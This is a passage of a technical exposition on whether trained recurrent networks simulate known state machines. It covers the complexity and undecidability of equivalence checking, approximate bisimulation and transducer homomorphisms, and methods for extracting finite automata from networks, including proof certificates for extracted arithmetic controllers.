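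A weaker standard of comparison does not help. *Hardness of Equivalence Checking for Composed Finite-State Systems* (Sawa and Jančar, 2008) extends the result to every relation between bisimulation and trace inclusion, which requires only that one system can perform every sequence of actions that the other can. *A lower bound on web services composition* (2008) proves the same lower bound even for components that run without synchronisation.

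These results apply to machines that may be nondeterministic. For deterministic ones, we can search for a counterexample with much less memory by guessing one input at a time and storing only the current states. But the search may have to go through exponentially many inputs, and no known method avoids this in general.

If the number of states is infinite, exact checking may be undecidable, meaning that no program can give the correct answer in every case, however long it runs. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* (Kučera and Jančar, 2005) surveys the results known by September 2004. At that time, one-counter nets, which have a finite control and a single counter that they cannot test for zero, were the only class of infinite-state systems for which anyone had found a method of deciding simulation between two members.

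Comparing an infinite system with a finite one is often easier, but it can also be undecidable. Kučera and Jančar prove this using the simulation game. The attacker's system consists of two counters, each of which can go up, go down or signal that it is at zero. The defender's system is a finite program that operates on two such counters. If the attacker makes a move that the program does not call for, the defender wins by moving to a state that allows every action forever. The attacker must therefore follow the program and can win only if it halts, which leaves the defender with no move. The finite system simulates the counters if and only if the program never halts, and no general method can decide whether a program halts. Both systems are deterministic.

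We can still settle particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable. With no limit on the number of flips, the counting machine and the history machine both have infinitely many states, yet a short argument showed that one simulates the other. We could make that argument because we knew how both machines work, which is what we are trying to find out for a trained network.

### What is known about recurrent networks

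The weights of a recurrent network are a compact description of a very large state machine. If the numbers in the network's memory can have any number of digits, the machine has infinitely many states. In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can then carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) stresses that the result assumes arbitrary precision and unlimited steps, whereas networks in practice take one step per input.

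The construction stores a whole stack of bits in one number. A stack is a list to which a program can add, and from which it can remove, only the top item. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the encoding, which represents the bits w_1, w_2, w_3, ... from the top down as

w_1/4 + w_2/16 + w_3/64 + ...

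The stack 101, for example, becomes 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. The network puts a new bit b on top by adding b to the number and dividing by 4, and removes the top bit by multiplying by 4 and subtracting that bit. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, since one can hold the tape to the left of the current position and the other the tape to the right. Each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold only about a dozen stored bits.

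Marzouk and de la Higuera used this construction to show that no program can decide whether a recurrent network and a finite machine always return the same outputs. Their networks give a probability for each possible next symbol, which in the proof is either the letter a or an end marker. The finite machine has one state and always gives probability 1/2 to each. The network runs some Turing machine, one step for each a that it reads, and one of the network's units stays at 0 until the Turing machine halts. While the unit is at 0, the network also gives 1/2 to each symbol. When the unit changes to 1, the probability of another a rises to 2/3. The network and the finite machine therefore always return the same outputs exactly when the Turing machine never halts.

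The same proof covers simulation in the functional sense. A machine with one state is minimal, so a state map from the network to it exists exactly when their outputs agree. A program that decided simulation would therefore decide whether the Turing machine halts. The proof needs unlimited precision and strings of unlimited length, but it doesn't need extra steps between inputs, because the computation advances each time the network reads the symbol a.

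*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) raised the question of whether one can decide if two networks assign the same probability to every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that this problem is also undecidable. They also show that limiting string length makes comparing a network with a finite machine decidable but still EXPTIME-hard. Difficulty here is measured relative to the length of the problem's description, and a limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down.

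These theorems concern methods that must work for every network, including those built by hand to run a Turing machine, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The undecidability proof covers only networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the result holds for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two smooth functions that many recurrent networks use.

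If each number in the memory has a fixed number of bits (finite precision), the network has finitely many states, so the lockstep check must eventually finish. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that recurrent networks whose units are either on or off recognise only the languages that finite automata recognise, provided they have finite precision and take one step per input. It also shows that recurrent networks without those two restrictions are as powerful as Turing machines.

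Marzouk and de la Higuera prove one hardness result that holds at finite precision. Given a network, a probabilistic automaton and a maximum string length, it is NP-hard to decide whether their probabilities differ by more than a given amount for some string within that length. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the network in this proof has two units and no memory, and it gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula and can produce the same string along many different paths. We therefore learn little from this result about comparing a trained network with a deterministic machine such as the counting machine.

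### How large the table of a real network is

In practice, the main obstacle to checking a finite-precision network exactly is the number of configurations. A network with 64 memory values of 32 bits each has 64 × 32 = 2,048 bits of memory, so it can have up to 2^2048 configurations, a 617-digit number. No computer could go through a table of that size.

Most of these configurations may never occur, and the check needs only those that some input sequence reaches. This makes exact checking feasible for short sequences of coin flips. There are 2^20, or about a million, sequences of 20 flips, and a network reading them passes through at most 2,097,151 states. At 256 bytes per state, that many states take up about 540 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The lockstep check could therefore compare such a network with the counting machine on every sequence of up to 20 flips. For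 40 flips, the states could take up more than 500 terabytes.

Continuous observations make it impractical to check every possible input sequence. A measurement stored as a 32-bit number can have about 4 billion values, so two measurements in a row give about 18 billion billion possible sequences. Researchers can test a sample of them, but two systems that match on the whole sample may still differ on other sequences.

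Even where exact checking is feasible, the result would almost always be "no". Rounding alone can make two machines fail the check even if they are isomorphic on paper. For example, the correct prediction after one head is 2/3, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. The estimating machine, which updates a running average, reaches the same state after HTH as after THH in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the two states may differ in the last digit.

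A trained network is further from an exact match, because training stops before the outputs are perfect. After one head it might predict 0.6669 instead of 2/3, and the check from the network to the counting machine would fail. In the opposite direction, the counting machine's state (1, 1) must map to a single network state, so the network's states after HT and after TH would have to agree in every bit of all 64 numbers. A network whose memory tracks the counts to four decimal places and a network that stores the entire sequence of flips would both fail in both directions. To distinguish them, a test has to measure how large the mismatches are.

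## Approximate simulation: allowing a measured error

Concurrency theorists ran into the problem of near misses when they added probabilities to transition systems. In 1991 Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined probabilistic bisimulation, which sorts states into classes. Two states may share a class only if, for every action, they have the same probability of moving into each class. Suppose one drinks machine jams on one coin in a hundred and another on one in ninety-nine. No probabilistic bisimulation links them, just as none links a machine that never jams to one that always jams.

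*Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) objects that exact bisimulation treats probabilities as labels, which either match or don't. In practice nobody knows a real system's probabilities exactly, and even a tiny change in them can make two bisimilar processes no longer bisimilar. Researchers therefore adopted metrics, which give each pair of processes a distance. Bisimilar processes are at distance zero, and nearly bisimilar ones are close together.

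### Girard and Pappas's approximate bisimulation

Mikulik and colleagues describe their 2020 test as "similar in spirit" to a method from control engineering. Antoine Girard and George Pappas wanted to prove that a physical system never reaches a dangerous state by checking a simpler system instead. A simplified system rarely matches the original exactly, so their 2005 paper, *Approximate Bisimulations for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, allows a bounded difference between the two systems' outputs.

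In this setting, each state has an output, and a metric measures how far apart two outputs are. A relation R is a δ-approximate bisimulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R, the outputs of s and t differ by at most δ and each system can match the other's moves as in ordinary bisimulation. The number δ is the precision, and δ = 0 gives ordinary bisimulation. If R links the starting states, the outputs stay within δ of each other forever, because every pair of matched moves leads to another pair in R. Small errors may occur at every step, but their combined effect on the outputs must never exceed δ.

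A continuous system has infinitely many pairs of states, so nobody can check them one by one. Girard and Pappas instead look for a bisimulation function V, which assigns a number to each pair. For deterministic systems it must satisfy

V(s, t) ≥ distance between the outputs of s and t,

V(s, t) ≥ V(s′, t′) whenever s and t move to s′ and t′ under the same label.

Since V never increases, its starting value limits all later differences in output. If a system has several possible moves, the second condition must hold for every move by either system when the other responds with its best match.

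They tried this on a system of three nonlinear equations and a linear approximation to it. Their first function met both conditions but never compared a variable with its counterpart in the other system. The precision it gives works out at about 10.4, which is useless because the outputs start at no more than about 6. A function built mainly from the differences between corresponding variables gave 0.679. For a linear approximation with only two variables, they obtained 0.590. Both figures are upper limits that depend on the choice of function, so they don't show that the two-variable approximation is closer to the nonlinear system.

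*Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) adds a one-way version, approximate simulation, in which only one system has to match the other's moves. Precisions add up along a chain. If one system matches a second with precision 0.1, and the second matches a third with precision 0.1, this guarantees only that the first matches the third with precision 0.2. Approximate simulation therefore doesn't sort systems into equivalence classes, as exact mutual simulation does, because a chain of close matches can connect two very different systems.

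They also proved that for deterministic systems, the best possible precision is the largest difference between the two systems' outputs. So even with an error allowed, the relational definition can't detect differences in how deterministic machines work internally. To detect surplus memory, we again need a function from states to states, now with an error allowed in the states as well as in the outputs.

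### How one-step errors add up

Suppose φ maps states of N to states of M, and we can measure distances between states of M. Exact simulation requires φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)). Approximate simulation requires only that the two sides differ by at most ε for every state s and input x.

Run both machines on the same inputs, and let e_n be the distance after n steps between the mapped state of N and the actual state of M. The map sends one starting state to the other, so e_0 = 0. Suppose also that M shrinks differences: if two of its states are a distance d apart and both receive the same input, their next states are at most λd apart, where λ is below 1. Each step then shrinks the old error and adds at most ε:

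e_{n+1} ≤ λe_n + ε.

Applying this n times gives

e_n ≤ ε(1 + λ + λ² + ... + λ^(n−1)) = ε(1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ) < ε/(1 − λ).

The total error is therefore bounded, however long the run. If λ = 1, the bound is nε, which grows without limit. If λ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The table gives the bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
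| 20 | 0.088 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 100 | just under 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

These are worst cases, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The counting machine has λ = 1, because a flip doesn't change the difference between two pairs of counts. A network that tracks the counts but adds 0.01 too much at every head would be off by 0.2 after 20 heads. The estimating machine is isomorphic to the counting machine, but after n flips, the next flip multiplies the difference between two estimates by (n + 2)/(n + 3), so an error of ε per flip in the estimate adds up to at most 11.4ε after 20 flips, compared with 20ε for the counts. The factor approaches 1, so this bound also grows without limit, though more slowly. The result of an approximate test therefore depends on the coordinates in which we measure the error, whereas exact simulation doesn't depend on how we name the states.

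Control engineers call a system incrementally stable if, roughly, its runs from different starting states converge. *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (Tabuada, Ames and colleagues, 2007) uses related notions to bound the error from projecting a system onto fewer dimensions. According to *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016), an algorithm can build a finite-state machine that approximates a continuous system if the system is stable in a similar sense. Using a finite machine avoids the infinite state sets that make exact checking hard. But many trained networks can't be stable in this way over all their states. For instance, a network that computes parity has to keep its "even" and "odd" states apart however many zeros it reads.

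### Transducers and the predictive minimal machine

These bounds imply that similar machines behave similarly. People who compare trained networks usually want to make the reverse inference, from similar outputs to similar internal states. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, investigates when this inference is valid.

Cifuentes uses "transducer" to mean a state machine whose starting state, outputs and transitions may be random. In state s, on input a, it returns output o and moves to state s′ with probability κ(s′, o | s, a). An outside observer can learn only its interface, which is the probability of each output sequence given each input sequence.

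Cifuentes builds on *AI in a vat* by Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), who wanted computationally efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. The inputs to such a world are the agent's actions, and the outputs are what the agent observes. The agent sees only this interface, so the tester can replace one simulated world with any other that has the same interface. One such world always exists, a transducer whose state is the complete history, which is the history machine in another setting. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, Borges's character who cannot forget.

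To find smaller worlds, they use homomorphisms, which extend the functional definition of simulation to random machines. If the inputs and outputs stay the same and the state map φ reaches every state of the second machine, the homomorphism is a reduction. For every state s and input a of the first machine, it must satisfy

κ_2(s′, o | φ(s), a) = the sum of κ_1(r, o | s, a) over all states r with φ(r) = s′,

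and φ must also carry one starting distribution over to the other.

Every deterministic behaviour has a minimal machine onto which all other machines with that behaviour map. Cifuentes reports that Rosas and colleagues showed that this is not true of transducers in general, but holds within two restricted families, linear and predictive transducers.

In a predictive transducer, the state contains no information about the future beyond what the past inputs and outputs provide. One transducer that can produce our coin flips draws the bias θ at the start, stores it and uses it for every flip. It isn't predictive, because θ is more informative about future flips than any history. The counting machine becomes a predictive transducer if it draws each flip at random, using its own prediction as the probability of heads.

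The minimal predictive transducer has one state for each class of histories that give the same probabilities to everything that may follow. For the coin, it is the counting machine. It is built by the Myhill–Nerode construction, with probabilities in place of fixed outputs. It comes from computational mechanics, the study of how much memory random processes have, and is known there as the ε-machine, or the ε-transducer if it takes inputs. (The ε does not refer to an error.) Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield proved in 2015 that it is minimal in a certain sense. Rosas and colleagues add that every world model an agent can calculate in real time maps onto it.

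### Identical behaviour from very different machines

Cifuentes relaxes reduction to ε-reduction, in which the two sides of the equation need to agree only within ε. The measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The limit applies to every state and input, and to the starting distributions.

Errors again add up along a chain of maps. Over n steps, the two machines' output distributions differ by at most (n + 1)ε, the same linear growth as with λ = 1. Over unlimited time they may differ completely. For example, a machine that always returns 0 and one that returns 1 with probability 0.01 at each step are only 0.01 apart at any step, but after 500 steps the second has returned at least one 1 with probability 99.3%. Cifuentes therefore also uses a discounted distance, which multiplies the difference after n steps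 by γ^n for some γ below 1, and proves that this distance is at most ε/(1 − γ)².

Similar machines thus behave similarly, at least for a while. To show that machines that behave similarly need not be similar, Cifuentes constructs two transducers with exactly the same interface. Both first return a marker, #, whatever the input. They then return 0 or 1 with equal probability and repeat that bit forever.

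- The small machine has three states. As it returns #, it moves at random into a state that always returns 0 or a state that always returns 1.
- The large machine has seven states. As it returns #, it tosses two coins and stores both results. The next input selects the first coin or the second, and the machine returns that coin's result from then on.

An outside observer cannot tell the machines apart, because the selected coin is fair either way. But the large machine has a state in which the first coin shows 0 and the second shows 1. In this state the output depends entirely on the input, whereas the output of the small machine doesn't depend on the input in any state. If φ sends this state to the one that always returns 0, an input that selects the second coin produces an error of 1, the largest possible. The other two choices give no smaller error.

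Mapping both machines to a third one doesn't help either, because the error is still 1 if the third machine has the same interface and at least 1/2 if it has a different one. Allowing small errors therefore doesn't let us infer structure from behaviour for transducers in general.

Neither machine is predictive, because each draws its random bits before they show in the outputs. The predictive minimal machine for this interface has four states: "before #", "after #", "repeating 0" and "repeating 1". It is larger than the small machine because it needs a separate state after #, when the bit is still undetermined.

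### The theorem for linear transducers

A linear transducer's state is a vector, and each input-output pair has a matrix that updates it. Any finite transducer becomes linear if we replace its state with a vector of the probabilities of being in each state. The general definition also allows negative entries, which cannot be probabilities.

The minimal linear transducer can be built from the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every history and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of the history's outputs followed by the continuation's outputs, given the inputs. The rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the transducer's dimension. In the example the rank is three, because the row for # is the sum of the rows for #0 and #1.

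The linear description also removes the obstacle in the counterexample. After returning #, the large machine is equally likely to be in any of its four two-coin states, so its vector is an even mixture of them. A linear map only has to map this mixture to an even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" in the small machine, so it never has to map the problematic state on its own.

Cifuentes proves that this agreement still holds approximately when behaviour changes slightly. Suppose an interface has a Hankel matrix of finite rank d, and a second interface differs from it by at most ε on sequences of every length. If ε is small enough, a linear map takes the second interface's minimal linear transducer to the first's with an error of at most 2Γε. To prove this, Cifuentes selects d rows and d columns of the matrix that form an invertible block, and Γ measures the size of the block's inverse. The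 block stays invertible when the probabilities change slightly, so the map reaches every state of the first transducer.

In the example, one choice of rows and columns gives Γ = 9, so a behavioural difference of 0.001 allows an error of 0.018. Γ can be very large if the histories that span the matrix have almost the same future.

The theorem covers only minimal transducers. A transducer with more memory than it needs must first map onto the minimal transducer with the same behaviour, and the final error depends on how much this map magnifies differences. Cifuentes finds no single bound on the magnification that holds for every such map under the theorem's norm (its measure of vector length). This seriously limits the theorem's use for trained networks, which may well have more memory than they need.

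The guarantee in the opposite direction, that similar linear machines behave similarly, is also weak. The bound grows with the number of possible output sequences. With two possible outputs and 20 steps, it is more than 11 million times ε.

### The theorem for predictive transducers

Predictive transducers have a different weakness, which Cifuentes shows with a process of independent fair bits. Its minimal machine has a single state, which returns 0 half the time. Cifuentes then changes the process so that if the first 20 bits are all 0, every later bit is also 0. The two processes differ by only 2^−20, about one in a million. But the changed process has a state that always returns 0, and that state can only be mapped to the original machine's single state. The error is therefore 1/2, however rare the exceptional history is.

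The positive theorem avoids this by using a stricter distance, which compares the two processes' futures after every possible history without giving less weight to rare ones. Both processes must allow the same histories. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the futures of any two states in the first process's minimal machine. If the second process is within ε of the first by this distance, and ε is less than both 1 and Δ/2, then every predictive transducer for the second process has an ε-reduction to the first's minimal machine.

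If two histories lead to the same state in the second process's minimal machine, they have the same future in the second process. In the first process, each history's future is within ε of that shared future, so the two futures are at most 2ε apart. Since 2ε is less than Δ, the histories also belong to the same state in the first process's minimal machine. The map is therefore well defined, and its one-step error is at most the difference in behaviour.

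Suppose the coin process ends after 20 flips with an end marker. The closest pairs of states are neighbouring counts after 19 flips, such as (9, 10) and (10, 9), whose predictions differ by 1/21. The theorem therefore applies if, after every history, the probabilities for the rest of the sequence are right to within some ε below 1/42, or about 0.024. With no limit on the number of flips, neighbouring counts have ever more similar futures, so Δ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

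Unlike the linear theorem, this one allows surplus memory. A deterministic network that predicts coin flips can be turned into a predictive transducer in the same way as the counting machine, and so can the history machine. If the network's predictions are good enough after every history, there is a map from the network onto the counting machine, whatever else the network stores. As in the exact case, this follows from behaviour alone, so the map's existence is not evidence about how the network organises its memory. The theorem does not provide a map from the counting machine to the network.

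### What Cifuentes assumes about neural networks

Cifuentes's proofs are only about transducers, and the paper reports no experiments on neural networks. The work was motivated by the observation that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains this by supposing that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The theorems support the hypothesis only if networks contain transducers of the right kind, which Cifuentes states as an assumption.

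Cifuentes cites experiments that found the structure of predictive transducers in transformers. Cifuentes suspects that linear transducers suit networks better, because networks represent information as vectors, but knows of no experiment that has found one inside a network. Cifuentes proposes training networks on data from known linear transducers and then looking for those transducers in the learned representations. The linear model still leaves out the nonlinear functions that networks apply between layers.

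The definition of ε-reduction may also be too strict for this purpose, since a single bad state violates it. Cifuentes suggests a version that lets the map fail completely on a small subset of states. The 2020 test is similarly tolerant because it averages its error over sampled runs, but it may also miss a failure that occurs only after rare histories.

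## Extracting a finite machine from a network and comparing that

In an older approach, researchers first turn the network into a finite machine small enough to write out, then compare that machine exactly with another, for instance by the lockstep check. This makes the comparison easy, but the extracted machine may not do what the network does.

### Cutting the state space into boxes

In the 1990s, several groups noticed that the states of recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings tend to form clusters. They suspected that these clusters correspond to the states of an automaton that the network has learned. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the clusters as follows:

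1. Divide the range of each of the N state neurons, which runs from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space into q^N boxes.
2. Run the network from its starting state on all strings, shortest first. Each box that it enters becomes a state of the extracted machine.
3. If the network enters a box it has visited before, record the transition but do not follow that path any further. The first network state to reach a box represents the whole box.
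4. When no new boxes turn up, minimise the machine.

The worked example has two state neurons and q = 3, which gives nine boxes, and the search reaches six of them. The extracted machine rejects any string with three zeros in a row. Four states are enough for this: three for strings that so far end in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and one for strings that already contain three zeros in a row.

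The boxes map each network state to a machine state, but this map may not preserve transitions or outputs. The procedure follows only one state per box, so it can miss other states in the box that behave differently.

Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. They then extracted machines with q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified all the training strings correctly. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest of these machines misclassified 0.02%. This suited Omlin and Giles, who wanted to recover the original automaton, but the machines were not faithful copies of the networks. A network and a machine with such different error rates must disagree on at least 4.5% of the strings. Omlin and Giles explain the networks' errors by internal states that become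 unstable as strings get longer. The states of a finite machine do not drift in this way.

The result also depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted different minimal machines from one network at q = 3, 6 and 8, and all of them fitted the training strings. They recommended choosing the smallest machine that fits the training data, because the larger ones that fitted it misclassified 4.41% of the long strings on average. The method also scales badly. When later researchers tried it with q = 2 on networks with 50 or more state values, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

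### Learning the machine from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) objected in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that earlier methods fix the boxes or clusters of network states in advance and cannot correct a partition that is too coarse. Their method uses L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it isn't, the reply must include a string that the machine misclassifies.

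L* keeps a table with a row for each string prefix in a finite list and a column for each suffix in another. Each entry records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state. This is the Myhill–Nerode construction with a finite list of suffixes instead of all possible ones. Each counterexample adds a suffix that separates prefixes the table had wrongly merged.

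Membership queries are easy, because we can run the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard for the reasons that make exact checking hard, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher machine:

1. Treat the network's whole state space as a single region, then explore it in parallel with the machine that L* proposes.
2. If the network and the proposed machine classify a string differently along the way, return that string as a counterexample.
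3. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed machine, find an ending on which those two states differ. Run the network on both strings with this ending added.
4. If the network disagrees with the proposed machine on either result, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
5. Accept the proposed machine once it agrees with the rougher one.

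Every state in the final machine exists because the network classifies some actual strings differently, so a bad partition cannot add unnecessary states, though it can make the search stop too early. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that the network agrees with either.

The method was tested on 54 networks trained on random languages, with a limit of 30 seconds each. In 36 cases it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case it accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

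The method may fail to produce a usable machine if a network has no compact description. One network classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found strings without an @ sign that the network accepted. After 178 seconds, L* produced a machine with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The search then ran out of time. The counterexamples were still useful because they showed that the network had not learned the intended rule.

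### Discrete bottlenecks for game-playing networks

Both methods assume a finite alphabet, but a network that plays a video game receives images. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made both the images and the network's memory discrete using autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Each unit of their codes could only be −1, 0 or 1.

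1. Let the trained network play, and record its memory states and the features it computes from the screen.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memory states and another on the screen features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that its memory and the screen features pass through a discrete code at every step. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
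4. Let the altered network play, list every code that occurs and every transition between codes, and minimise the resulting machine.

In the game Pong, minimisation reduced one machine from 373 states to three, and the smaller machine still achieved the original network's score of 21. Its next state depends only on the current observation, so the Pong network was reacting to the screen without using its memory. The machine extracted from the Bowling network plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching the game.

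The size of the machine again depends on how the method divides the states. For Bowling, a memory code of 64 units gave 33 states after minimisation and one of 128 units gave 24, although both machines scored 60, like the original network. The effect was larger on a simpler task, in which Koul and colleagues trained a network to accept strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. This task takes four states, and they extracted those four with a code of 16 units, but obtained 115 states and an accuracy of 96% with a code of 8.

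Extraction can also fail in rare situations. The original Breakout network scored 773, but no extracted machine scored more than 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the altered network never did, because the autoencoders had reconstructed this rare state badly. Further training can repair some such errors, but the extracted machine then describes the retrained network, which may differ from the original.

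*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* returned to the bottleneck method in 2020, for policies trained in any way. When any of these methods ends with a minimal machine, comparing the machines cannot show that two networks run the same algorithm, because a minimal machine depends only on behaviour. The comparison can cover inputs of every length, but it cannot distinguish a network that counts flips from one that stores them all.

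### Proving that an extracted machine follows an expert

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that the machines they extract from networks match a known algorithm on every valid input. The networks are controllers that work on a grid of symbols, much as a person does sums on squared paper. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell or stops. Because the numbers stay on the grid, the controller needs only a few states, however long the numbers are.

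In the main type of controller, the symbol x that it reads selects a matrix A[x], which updates the state h:

h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}.

Two more matrices, also selected by x_t, score the possible symbols to write and the possible moves, and the controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move.

To extract a finite machine, Papazov and colleagues run the trained controller, record its states, and link any two within a distance ε of each other. Each connected group becomes a state of the machine. If a group has several successors for the same symbol, they merge the successors. If a group has two different actions for the same symbol, they halve ε and start again. For a second type of controller, whose matrices contain probabilities, they train further with a penalty that pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, then keep only the most probable transition and action.

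Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs, which they call certificates, covering addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, and an interpreter that can run any Turing machine on binary input. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs. The researchers checked the arguments, and programs check the finite tables the proofs rely on.

The expert for binary addition is a hand-written program with 11 states. The first extraction method gave a machine with 22 states, and the second gave one with 17. To add two numbers written as a + b, the expert works as follows:

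1. Write a marker in the row below, under the last digit of a.
2. Erase the last remaining digit of b and carry its value along the lower row to the marker.
3. Move up and add the digit to the one above the marker, carrying a 1 to the left if necessary.
4. Return to the marker, move it one place to the left and repeat from step 2.
5. When no digits of b remain, erase the plus sign and the marker, then stop.

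The table shows steps 9 to 17 of the 26 that the expert takes to compute 1 + 1, with each machine's state before each step.

| Symbol read | Symbol written, move | Expert | 22-state machine | 17-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the digit of b) | blank, down | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| blank | blank, left | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| blank | blank, left | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| + (the marker) | +, up | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 1 (the digit of a) | 0, left | 5 | 10 | 1 |
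| blank | 1, down | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| blank | blank, right | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| + (the marker) | blank, left | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| blank | +, up | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All three machines take the same actions throughout. To prove this for numbers of any length, Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's procedure into 27 phases, such as "add one above marker" and "propagate a carry". Each phase has one expert state, one or more corresponding states of the extracted machine, and a list of the symbols the expert may read at that point.

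The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that before every step, the two machines have identical grids, are at the same cell and are in states that belong to the same phase. This claim is true at the start. If it is true before some step, both machines read the same symbol. The certificate shows that for every phase, every corresponding state and every permitted symbol, both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter states that belong to the same next phase. The claim is therefore true before the next step. Both machines also stop at the same time, because they can stop only by entering the final phase.

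For example, in the phase "add one above marker", the expert is in state 5 and the 22-state machine is in state 10. If both read 0, they write 1 and move down. If both read 1, they write 0, move left, and enter the phase "propagate a carry", where their states are 6 and 18. The certificate needs only 50 such checks for the 22-state machine and 52 for the 17-state one.

The checks cover only permitted symbols, so the proof must also show that the expert never reads any others. Let A be the value of a, and let b_0, b_1, ... be the digits of b from right to left. After the expert has processed k digits of b, the upper row to the left of the plus sign contains the value

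A + b_0 + 2b_1 + ... + 2^(k−1) b_{k−1},

and the marker is under the place for the next digit. Each round removes one digit from the right of b and moves the marker one place left, so the distance between the next digit and the marker never changes. If b has n digits, this distance is n + 1, which is at least two. After moving down with a digit, the expert therefore always reads at least two blanks before it reaches the marker.

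The 17-state machine and the expert are equivalent only because neither ever reaches the marker after just one blank. If they did, the 17-state machine would erase the marker and move down, whereas the expert would leave it in place and move up.

### Different state counts, same visible procedure

The certificates count machines as equivalent if they read, write and move identically at every step, however many states they have. This is much stricter than requiring the same final sum, because a controller that added the digits in a different order would fail even if its answers were always right. The certificates use the relational form of simulation, which for deterministic machines compares only outputs. Here the outputs include every intermediate action, so a certificate proves that the machines follow the same visible procedure, but not that they organise their memory in the same way.

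The functional definition does distinguish the three machines. The published tables pair each state of the 22-state machine with exactly one expert state, which gives a state map, so the expert simulates the 22-state machine on all inputs that can occur. No map exists in the opposite direction, because the expert's state 5 corresponds to states 8, 9 and 10 of the 22-state machine. No map exists in either direction between the expert and the 17-state machine. In the table above, the 17-state machine is in state 13 once when the expert is in state 3 and once when the expert is in state 5.

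The earlier result that all machines with the same behaviour map onto one minimal machine does not apply here, because it assumes that any symbol may come next. When some symbols can never occur in a given state, there may be several incompatible ways to merge states. The extraction method also produces some of the 22 states. The extracted machine has one state for the first digit of a and another for the later digits, while the expert uses a single state for both. The two states differ only in that the first never reads a plus sign, but the method leaves unobserved transitions undefined and does not merge states whose undefined transitions differ. A larger state count therefore does not necessarily show that the network has surplus memory.

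### What the training had to supply

The controllers learned from traces of the expert's work. Each trace lists the symbol read, the symbol written and the move at every step, but not the expert's states. For binary addition, the main type of controller needed only 25 traces, all on numbers with at most three digits. Ordinary training data, made up of questions and answers, contains much less information. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone.

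The controllers had thus learned to copy the expert's procedure action by action, so the certificates are not evidence that networks find this procedure on their own. They do show that training can produce a general rule from very short examples. This was not guaranteed, because Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that reproduces every trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Their own training also sometimes failed to produce a general rule. They trained nine controllers of the main type on binary addition, with different schedules. All nine passed tests on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also passed when each number consisted of a single repeated digit.

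### An exact verdict on the machine or an approximate one on the network

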